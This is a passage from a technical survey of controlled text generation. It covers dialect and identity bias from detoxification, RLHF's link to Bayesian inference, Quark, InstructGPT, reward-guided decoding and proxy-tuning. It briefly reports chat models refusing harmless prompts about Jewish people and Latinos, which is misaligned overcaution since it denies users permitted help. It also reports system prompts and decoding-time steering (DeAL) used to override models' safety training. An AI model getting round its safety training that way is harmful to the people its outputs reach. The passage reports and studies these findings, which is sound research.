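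*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

The Wikipedia figures imply that "gay" appears in 3 percent of toxic comments but only about 0.23 percent of the others. If the expert and anti-expert in DExperts reproduced these frequencies, the anti-expert would give the word about 13 times the probability that the expert did. At α = 2.0, the setting for detoxification, DExperts would then divide the word's probability by more than 150 before rescaling. If the two models ignored context, they would apply this penalty to a wedding announcement as well as to an insult. Real models do use context, but they have seen harmless uses least often.

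### Four methods on paired tweets

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether detoxified models show this bias. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: PPLM, GeDi, further pretraining on non-toxic comments, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments, excluding comments that 10 to 50 percent of annotators considered toxic.

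Xu and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on existing tweets, without having the models generate text at this stage. For dialect, they used tweets in African American English (AAE) and versions of the same tweets that people had rewritten in White-aligned English. For identity groups, they collected 1,000 tweets containing at least one of 26 words, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "Mexican". They used Perspective API to exclude toxic tweets from both tests.

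Detoxification raised perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but raised it much more on harmless tweets in AAE and on those with identity words. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets. The dialect comparison is more reliable because each AAE tweet has a White-aligned counterpart with the same meaning. The identity tweets have no such counterparts, so differences in subject or style may account for part of their increase.

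Stronger steering widened the perplexity gap between AAE and White-aligned English. Perplexity on AAE was about three times as high without GeDi and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Steering therefore reduced the probability of a typical AAE token by a factor about 130 times larger than for a typical White-aligned token.

GeDi's perplexity was nearly infinite at its usual strength, ω = 30, and Xu and colleagues used ω = 0.3 for their main comparison. A few tokens with probabilities near zero are enough to make perplexity this high, even if the text GeDi generates reads well.

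They therefore also had people judge the models' writing. Each model received the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and continued each one for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2 on toxicity, fluency, style and whether it stayed on topic. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's text less on topic than GPT-2's, and every method except further pretraining made the text less fluent.

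Quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English (AAE). GeDi won the topic comparison half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. After an AAE tweet about a man disrespecting a woman, GeDi generated "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". After the White-aligned version, it generated "so I said that she shouldn't wear", which is unfinished but related to the story.

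### Filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues found similar effects when they detoxified a model by removing documents from its training data. Their strictest filter, with a threshold of 0.05, left 22 percent of the documents. They measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Wikipedia sentences about actors and four ethnic groups in the United States, and on tweets in the two dialects.

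Filtering can create gaps in loss between groups as well as widen existing ones. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised it more for sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and had the largest increase. Filtering widened an existing gap for AAE, which already had a loss of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English. Only 0.07 percent of the documents in the original training set were in AAE.

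The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective API flagged as toxic, and in 30.2 percent of those flagged with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. Lowering the toxicity score further could therefore remove many harmless mentions of gay people.

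Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The table compares Perspective API's results with human ratings of 100 continuations per model and dialect. The human ratings range from 0 (nobody found the text toxic) to 1 (everyone did).

| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Toxicity probability (Perspective API) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
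| Strictest filter | Toxicity probability (Perspective API) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered | Average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | Average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective API, the model was more toxic after AAE prompts both before and after filtering. The human raters saw no clear difference, although the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 could have hidden a small one.

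Both studies found that detoxification damaged text in AAE and text about minority groups more than other text, but their results on text quality differ. Welbl and colleagues' raters noticed almost no change in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt. Consistency was slightly higher with PPLM (0.96) than with the unmodified model (0.92). For this test, Welbl and colleagues used prompts from web pages rather than tweets, and they removed PPLM's most repetitive texts beforehand. Xu and colleagues' raters chose between two continuations, which can turn a slight difference into a clear majority.

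Welbl and colleagues' findings on dialect come from models trained on filtered data, so most of the evidence on how decoding-time steering affects dialect comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments with a single base model.

### Perplexity and quality of service

A model with high perplexity on AAE is unlikely to write AAE, but it may still serve AAE speakers well. GeDi and DExperts change only the output probabilities, so the base model processes the prompt as before and could still answer a question written in AAE well in White-aligned English. Some speakers may prefer this. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. But a program that completes a user's own sentences fails AAE speakers if it can't write the dialect.

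The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. Perplexity doubles if every word becomes half as likely, or if one word in twenty becomes a million times less likely and the others don't change. In the second case, the affected words might be reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without offence. Welbl and colleagues think a language model generally shouldn't use these terms, because it has no identity of its own.

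A small increase can also hide a serious bias. Suppose a filter accepts disfavoured texts with probability ε and all others with certainty, and generates again after each rejection. Welbl and colleagues prove that for a text of n tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.18, or a 20 percent rise in perplexity. Such a filter could block almost every text about female actors with little effect on perplexity. Xu and colleagues didn't report perplexity for their filter, reasoning that filtering happens after generation and so doesn't change the model's perplexity.

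The human ratings are therefore better evidence that the models serve AAE speakers worse, since an off-topic continuation is of little use in any dialect. But the ratings cover only 50 prompts per dialect, and the paper doesn't report whether the crowdworkers knew AAE.

### How much comes from the labels

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels because four quite different methods all produced it. But all four methods also used a dataset of online comments, so tweets in AAE were probably unfamiliar to every classifier and guiding model. Unreliable estimates on unfamiliar text could damage AAE even if every label were fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the change from comments to tweets probably explains part of the damage to White-aligned text as well. Training the same guiding model once with the original labels and once with corrected ones would test the labels' effect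 directly, but neither study did this.

The filter returns ordinary GPT-2 text, yet its continuations were also worse for AAE prompts than for White-aligned ones, which is some evidence that unfamiliar text isn't the whole explanation. If the classifier had made only random errors on AAE, it would have picked continuations of average quality. The lower ratings suggest that it systematically picked poor ones, such as those that changed the subject or dropped the dialect.

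*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar text more directly, using filters that block prompts to image generators. One filter's rate of wrongly blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. The researchers also added typos that changed standard prompts by a comparable amount, but these did not account for the errors. The gaps for Indian English were close to zero, so a filter's bias against one dialect doesn't imply the same bias against others.

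Whatever the source of the bias, stronger steering amplifies it. Weaker steering protects the dialect, but it also leaves more of the toxic text.

### Remedies

One proposed remedy is to tell annotators which dialect they are reading. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. The share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets fell from 42.5 to 33.1 percent when the instructions named the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The lower rates may partly reflect the workers' wish not to appear prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that annotation instructions can change the labels, but it did not measure how much a classifier trained on the new labels would improve.

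Balancing the training data has more direct support. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words. They matched the passages to the comments by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on template sentences such as "I am a <identity> person, ask me anything". The total variation in false-positive rates between identity words fell by 29 percent. It rose slightly when they added the same number of random passages instead, so the improvement came from the balance rather than the amount of data. The classifier's score on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, where 1 is perfect.

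The method is harder to apply to dialect, because Wikipedia articles contain many harmless sentences with the word "gay" but little AAE, and a dialect differs in grammar as well as vocabulary. Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, whose Perspective API still produced many false alarms for "gay" in Welbl and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Welbl and colleagues suggest that their low thresholds may have contributed, because Jigsaw tuned its corrections for the higher thresholds that websites use for moderation.

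Recruiting annotators from the groups concerned is another option, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research from 2022 in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Choosing different annotators should therefore change the labels on both kinds of text. It wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of toxic labels overall, because LGBTQ+ people in the survey by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

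These studies tested remedies on labels or classifiers, not on steered language models. A fairer classifier should make steering fairer, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Newer classifiers and reward models

The open classifiers that could replace Perspective API have similar problems. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored AAE text on average 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard American English text, and 8.8 times as high for identity-based hate. These averages don't show how much of the difference is error, because the AAE sample could have contained more abuse.

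*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to identify hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech, which argues against hate speech and often uses similar words. They also missed hate speech that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A model steered by such a classifier could avoid naming a group while still expressing contempt for it in polite language.

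Reward models, which score a chat model's answers, show a less consistent bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Translating the prompts and answers into AAE lowered accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, a drop that was statistically significant for 12 models. When someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that revealed it, but reversed the ranking when the question was in AAE. All 17 also gave higher scores to White-aligned answers than to AAE ones, even when the prompt was in AAE.

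A rule-based program made these translations, and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of similar output at only about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may partly have been penalising awkward writing. When the AAE texts were written or spoken by people and human translators produced the White-aligned versions, six models scored the White-aligned versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE texts higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test was also limited, because it used social media posts and transcribed speech without prompts, whereas reward models normally score answers to questions.

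### Refusals by chat models

Identity words can also make chat models refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latinos. In one example, the older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to text that included "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" and warned about discrimination. The models in the study were often less careful with harmful prompts about disability.

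*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B on completing sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE and didn't mention race. The answers to these AAE instructions were closer to the original Wikipedia text than answers to standard English instructions, but they were also more negative, particularly on politics and religion.

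Haq and Saldías conclude that safety-trained models respond too much to explicit identity words and too little to other signals. But their evidence on dialect is narrow. They represented AAE with one artificial instruction that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the sentences to be completed came from Wikipedia, so the models never had to work with a longer passage in the dialect.

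## The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chat models mostly use further training, not decoding-time methods, to control what their models write. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the model's weights, but in theory it aims at the same kind of distribution as PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. People read the opening of a book passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score continuations. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write high-scoring text, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Using 5,000 human comparisons, they produced a model whose continuations judges preferred to the original's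 88 percent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions.

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time.

### What the training aims for

Let p be the starting model, r(x) the reward for a text x, and q the model in training. RLHF tries to maximise:

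J(q) = average of r(x) over texts from q − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best possible q, define a new distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p and leaves:

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

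The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating a distribution that is hard to compute.

Let the reward be the log-probability that the text has the attribute, r(x) = log p(a|x). With β = 1, exp(r(x)) is p(a|x), so the optimum is p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(x|a), the distribution PPLM is designed to sample from. With β = 1/ω and ω > 1, the optimum is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x)^ω, which favours the attribute more strongly than p(x|a) does.

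If we treat the three sentences in the film example as complete texts, β = 1 gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule did, and β = 1/2 gives the same ones as GeDi's formula at ω = 2. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues instead used a sentiment classifier's log odds as the reward. With β = 1, that reward gives the same result as DExperts at α = 1, because DExperts also multiplies by odds.

### Whole texts and single tokens

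GeDi uses the same exponent ω but applies it at every token, which is different from applying it to whole texts. Suppose a model starts a text with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Half of the texts that begin with A certainly have the attribute, and the other half certainly don't. Every text that begins with B has the attribute with probability 0.5.

The average is 0.5 for both openings, so the two approaches give the same result at ω = 1. At ω = 2, a token-by-token method squares the averages, which gives 0.25 for both, so it still picks A half the time. Sharpening whole texts squares before averaging, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so two thirds of the texts should begin with A. GeDi's length normalisation and filter take it further from the whole-text formula.

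### Khalifa and colleagues: starting from the target

Ziegler and colleagues had already stated the formula for p* in 2019. They used it to estimate the best reward obtainable at a given distance from the starting model. Their trained models fell well short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) started by defining the target distribution as the one that meets a set of requirements while staying as close as possible to the base model in KL divergence. They used an older theorem from information geometry to show that exactly one such distribution exists if the requirements can be met. If every text must pass a yes-or-no test, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that pass, which is also NADO's target.

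RLHF with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing has a different optimum, because failing texts keep some probability. If one text in a thousand passes before training and β is 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of passing by e⁵ ≈ 148, but only about 13 percent of the output then passes. A reward of log p(a|x) avoids this because it is minus infinity for a text that certainly fails.

The theorem also covers requirements on the distribution of outputs, which no classifier of single texts can express. A GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7 percent of the time. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50 percent, and their training method, GDC, raised the share to about 36 percent.

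In 17 tests with required words, topics or sentiments, GDC stayed closer to the base model than reinforcement learning did and produced more varied text. When the target was very positive text, a model trained with Ziegler and colleagues' objective, which includes a KL penalty, produced the same sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 samples, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee variety.

Training also struggles to match the target distribution exactly. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million samples from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. Although these were correct samples from the target distribution, the version that best predicted held-out examples used the word in only 56 percent of its texts, whereas rejection sampling would have reached 100 percent, but more slowly.

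### Korbak and colleagues: RLHF as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) made the connection to decoding-time methods explicit. It treats the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and p* as the posterior. In its worked example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. RLHF approximates the posterior by adjusting a model's weights, while rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM are attempts to sample from it without changing the weights.

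They argue that this separates two kinds of failure, a wrong target and a poor approximation of the target. The biases in the previous section are mostly errors in the target. If a classifier gives a harmless text in African American English a 0.3 probability of being non-toxic when 0.9 would be right, the target at β = 1 gives that text a third of the weight it should have. A better sampler or more training would only match this wrong target more closely.

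Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Those settings can be far from plain conditioning. Ouyang and colleagues got the best results with β between 0.01 and 0.02. Their reward differences are log odds, so an answer that people would prefer to another 60 percent of the time scores about 0.4 higher. At β = 0.02, the optimum multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's by e²⁰, or several hundred million. A model that reached this optimum would have very little variety, so the result must depend heavily on where training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related point that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping early.

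The formula expresses the reward in terms of the ratio between the tuned model's probabilities and the starting model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

### Quark on the toxicity benchmark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, compared a training-based method directly with the decoding-time ones. Quark repeats three steps:

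1. The model writes continuations, and a scorer rates them.
2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own special token.
3. The model trains on every group, with the group's token in front of the text and a KL penalty that keeps it near the original.

At generation time, the program puts the token for the best group before the prompt. The tokens work like CTRL's control codes, except that the model keeps producing new and better examples for them.

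Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts used to test DExperts. They also trained a model with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. The last column shows results on story prompts, which neither model was trained on.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability, story prompts |
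|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Both trained models have much lower toxicity scores than DExperts on the standard prompts, but the comparison favours them because Perspective API both supplied the reward during training and scored the results. Lu and colleagues also copied the standard-prompt scores for GeDi and DExperts from the 2021 paper, and the classifier may have changed before they scored Quark in 2022.

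Human judges saw a smaller difference. They found Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 10 percent. When they compared Quark with GPT-2 further pretrained on non-toxic text, they found each model's text less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons, even though the GPT-2 model's toxicity probability was ten times as high as Quark's. Such comparisons are insensitive to differences in toxicity, as in the DExperts study, but these results don't support the Quark paper's statement that judges rated Quark less toxic than every alternative.

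The fluency figures are harder to use. The paper gives a perplexity of 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts, but these evidently come from different calculations, since it lists unsteered GPT-2 at 11.3 and the DExperts paper lists it at 25.5. Relative to its own baseline, Quark raised perplexity by about 10 percent and DExperts by about 27 percent, so Quark probably reduced fluency less, though the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

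Removing the KL penalty made little difference in Quark's validation tests. Toxicity probability went from 0.035 to 0.031 and perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3. Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity probability much more, to 0.014, but also cut the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43.

### InstructGPT and the respectful prompt

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of the model's answers, and then used PPO to train the model against that reward. They tested toxicity on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to cover all levels of toxicity evenly. In some runs, they put an instruction before the prompt, asking for either a polite and respectful completion or one that was as biased and offensive as possible.

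| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on written answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

These are Perspective API scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, which always chose the most probable token. They are not comparable with scores for the worst of 25 random samples.

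InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default. It was about 16 percent less toxic when the instruction asked for respectful output, and much more toxic when the instruction asked for offensive output. Human ratings of 1,729 prompts also showed an advantage only with the respectful instruction. GPT-3 hardly reacted to that instruction, so the training made the model respond to instructions, whether they asked for less toxicity or more. Changing the sign of α similarly reverses the effect of DExperts.

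This result provides little evidence about how far RLHF can reduce toxicity when that is the goal, because the contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the Quark experiments, the same algorithm, PPO, lowered toxicity scores a great deal when the reward measured toxicity. However, toxicity still depended on the instructions in later models. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI models up to GPT-4 on the same prompts and found that a system prompt designed to override their training could make them produce toxic text.

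### Why training took over in chat models

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and other fine-tuned models, but not with GeDi or DExperts, so we have to infer from costs and results why developers came to rely on training.

The cost of serving the model is probably one reason. A model trained on human feedback runs at the same speed as the original, while GeDi and DExperts have to run extra models for every token. Training is expensive, but developers pay for it once. InstructGPT's final supervised and PPO runs used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures exclude the reward model, the experiments and the pay of about 40 contractors. For a model with many users, even a modest extra cost per token would soon exceed the cost of training.

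Training on preferences can also improve many qualities at once, including some that nobody has defined. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. A decoding-time method would need a separate guide and weight for each quality. Even for a single attribute, training on preferences can work better than using a ready-made classifier. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, judges preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on a review classifier's scores 77 percent of the time. But one overall reward doesn't improve every quality. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

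The third likely reason is that users can write an instruction instead of training a classifier. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples but did not measure it. The later comparisons, in which prompted chat models matched or beat FUDGE and DExperts on sentiment, are stronger evidence that instructions can replace a classifier for common attributes.

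### What developers gave up

With DExperts, a user can change α for every request, whereas RLHF applies β during training, so changing it requires another run. Quark keeps some of this flexibility because the user can choose among five reward tokens. Developers can delete the tokens for toxic text before releasing the model. An instruction such as "be a little more formal" also adjusts the output, but not on a numerical scale.

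RLHF also makes it harder to separate the control of one attribute from the rest of the model. A website that uses GeDi can replace the toxicity guide when its rules change, or switch it off and get the original model back. RLHF spreads the effect of the reward through the model's weights, together with the contractors' other preferences. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

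Changing the weights can damage unrelated abilities too. GPT-3's BLEU score on French-to-English translation with examples in the prompt fell from 39.9 to 26.6 after PPO. Mixing the original pretraining text into the training brought it back to 36.8. Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead, using a smaller model, but even with β at 100 times its usual value, performance on two reading-comprehension tests did not fully recover.

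They proposed, among other next steps, combining RLHF with control codes or with a smaller model that adjusts the sampling, as PPLM does.

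## Later methods built on classifier guidance, expert ensembles and activation steering

After RLHF became standard, researchers kept developing decoding-time methods, often using the reward models and tuned chat models that RLHF had produced. Some of this work explicitly builds on FUDGE, DExperts or PPLM, while other work derives a similar formula in a different way.

### Reward models in place of attribute classifiers

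Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, present their method, RAD, as an improvement on weighted decoding, and cite GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts as earlier examples. Like FUDGE, RAD has a small model score each likely next token by judging the unfinished text. RAD's model predicts a reward between 0 and 1, so it can learn from graded labels, such as the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. For the k most likely tokens, the new probabilities are:

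P̃(next token | prefix) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · exp(β · reward)

FUDGE multiplies each candidate's probability by the classifier's probability itself. If two candidates have scores of 0.01 and 0.001, FUDGE raises the first's probability tenfold relative to the second's, while RAD at β = 10 raises it by only 9 percent. With scores of 0.99 and 0.90, the relative increase is 10 percent for FUDGE and a factor of about 2.5 for RAD. RAD therefore distinguishes sharply between high-scoring candidates but has little effect when all the scores are near zero.

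Deng and Raffel tested RAD on the detoxification prompts from the DExperts study and rescored the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective API. With k = 20 and β = 50, RAD's toxicity probability was 0.014, compared with 0.021 for DExperts and 0.257 for unsteered GPT-2.

The paper also reports a much lower perplexity for RAD than for DExperts, 13.1 against 32.4. The comparison is unreliable because the two figures evidently come from different calculations, as in the Quark paper. Sampling from only 20 candidate tokens also lowers perplexity. At β = 10, RAD's perplexity was 12.5 with 20 candidates and 16.9 with 50.

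Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, connect FUDGE to reinforcement learning. Their scorer estimates V, the average reward that the base model's completions of a prefix would receive, and they multiply each candidate token's probability by exp(λV). They prove that training a classifier as FUDGE does yields an estimate of V if the training texts come from the base model. Their own version, CD-Q, instead trains the estimate of V for a prefix to match the average estimate after one more token. NADO used the same condition as a regulariser, but Mudgal and colleagues take it from reinforcement learning, where it is a Bellman equation.

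This formula is optimal for a reward and KL penalty applied at each token. As with GeDi's exponent, this per-token optimum differs from the whole-text optimum that is the target of RLHF.

Token-by-token control worked well for making answers longer but barely improved their helpfulness and harmlessness. Mudgal and colleagues got much better results by having the base model write several short blocks of text, keeping the one with the highest V, and repeating until the answer was complete. Choosing among six blocks at a time lengthened answers about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers, but choosing among complete answers still worked best for helpfulness and harmlessness.

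The scorers' accuracy may explain the difference. Given two answers, they picked the one people preferred 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model they had learned from. An inaccurate scorer probably does less damage when choosing between passages the base model wrote than when changing the probability of every word.

DeAL avoids scoring unfinished text. For each candidate token, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, have the model write up to 32 more tokens and score the result. The program then picks the candidate with the highest value of:

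log p(text so far) + λ · score(text with its continuation)

DeAL's score can come from a reward model or a simple rule, such as a word limit. Huang and colleagues trace the method to A* search, an older algorithm that estimates how promising each partial solution is, rather than to FUDGE or GeDi. Like FUDGE, DeAL looks ahead, but it generates one likely continuation, while FUDGE predicts an average over many.

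They compared DeAL with RLHF on Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model, using the same reward model for both. Human annotators judged the answers.

| Method | Harmless answers to malicious questions | Helpful answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
| RLHF | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF and DeAL | 93% | 70% |

DeAL matched RLHF on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, and combining the two worked at least as well as either alone. Huang and colleagues also tested malicious questions to which they had added the first words of a compliant answer. With a prompt that asked for safe behaviour, only 20 percent of answers were harmless, compared with 73 percent with DeAL. But DeAL can also steer a model away from safe behaviour, and they used it to override Dolly's fine-tuning in all four examples they tried.

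### Transferring tuning from a small model to a large one

Alisa Liu, who led the work on DExperts, later used its formula to give a large model the benefits of fine-tuning without changing its weights. In proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced, the expert is a small tuned model, such as a chat model, and the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning:

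P̃(next token | prefix) = softmax(z_large + z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. Here the expert and anti-expert differ in everything the small model learned during tuning, whereas in DExperts they differ mainly in one attribute.

For example, suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The question comes from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), but the probabilities here are invented.

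| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Ratio of small models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The small tuned model tends to answer with a place but can't identify the right one. The large model encodes the fact that Ma was born in Paris but tends to answer with the year. Combining the two gives the correct answer, Paris.

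Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with and without chat tuning, to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. They report that this closed 88 percent of the gap between the large model and its own chat version, averaged over five measures. The average hides a wide range:

| Measure | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
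| Arithmetic word problems (accuracy) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (accuracy) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic. It did better than direct tuning on open-ended answers to misleading questions, which raises the average. The small chat model also did well on several of these measures by itself, so it is fairer to look at how much the large model added. It added 9 points on arithmetic and about 3 to 6 on the other measures where there was room to improve.

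The benefit was smaller still for programming. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on code solved 68.9 percent of one set of problems within ten attempts. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7 percent when steered by the smaller one and 89.2 percent when tuned directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining helps little once a model has specialised in code.

Mitchell and colleagues had published the same formula a few months earlier under the name emulated fine-tuning. They derive it from the KL-regularised optimum described in the previous section, by treating the log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned model as a reward. They discuss contrastive decoding as related work but not DExperts, so they seem to have reached the formula independently. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the two methods share it.

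Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what a model learns at each stage of training. They combined large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning, and the reverse, in three families of models. Larger pretraining mostly made answers more accurate, while larger-scale tuning mostly made them more helpful. Steering a large untuned model with a small tuned one gave nearly 70 percent of the large tuned model's improvement in factual accuracy. GPT-4 judged the answers, and it agreed with crowdworkers only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77 percent of them.

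They also trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their log-ratios in different proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the answers smoothly between the two goals without further training, which ordinary RLHF cannot do.

### Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

*Contrastive Decoding* cites DExperts as the closest earlier work but has a different goal, which is to improve text in general. The expert is a large language model, and the "amateur" is a small one from the same family. Small models are more prone to repeat themselves and lose the thread, so the method favours words that the large model considers much more likely than the small one does:

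score = log p_large(token | prefix) − log p_small(token | prefix)

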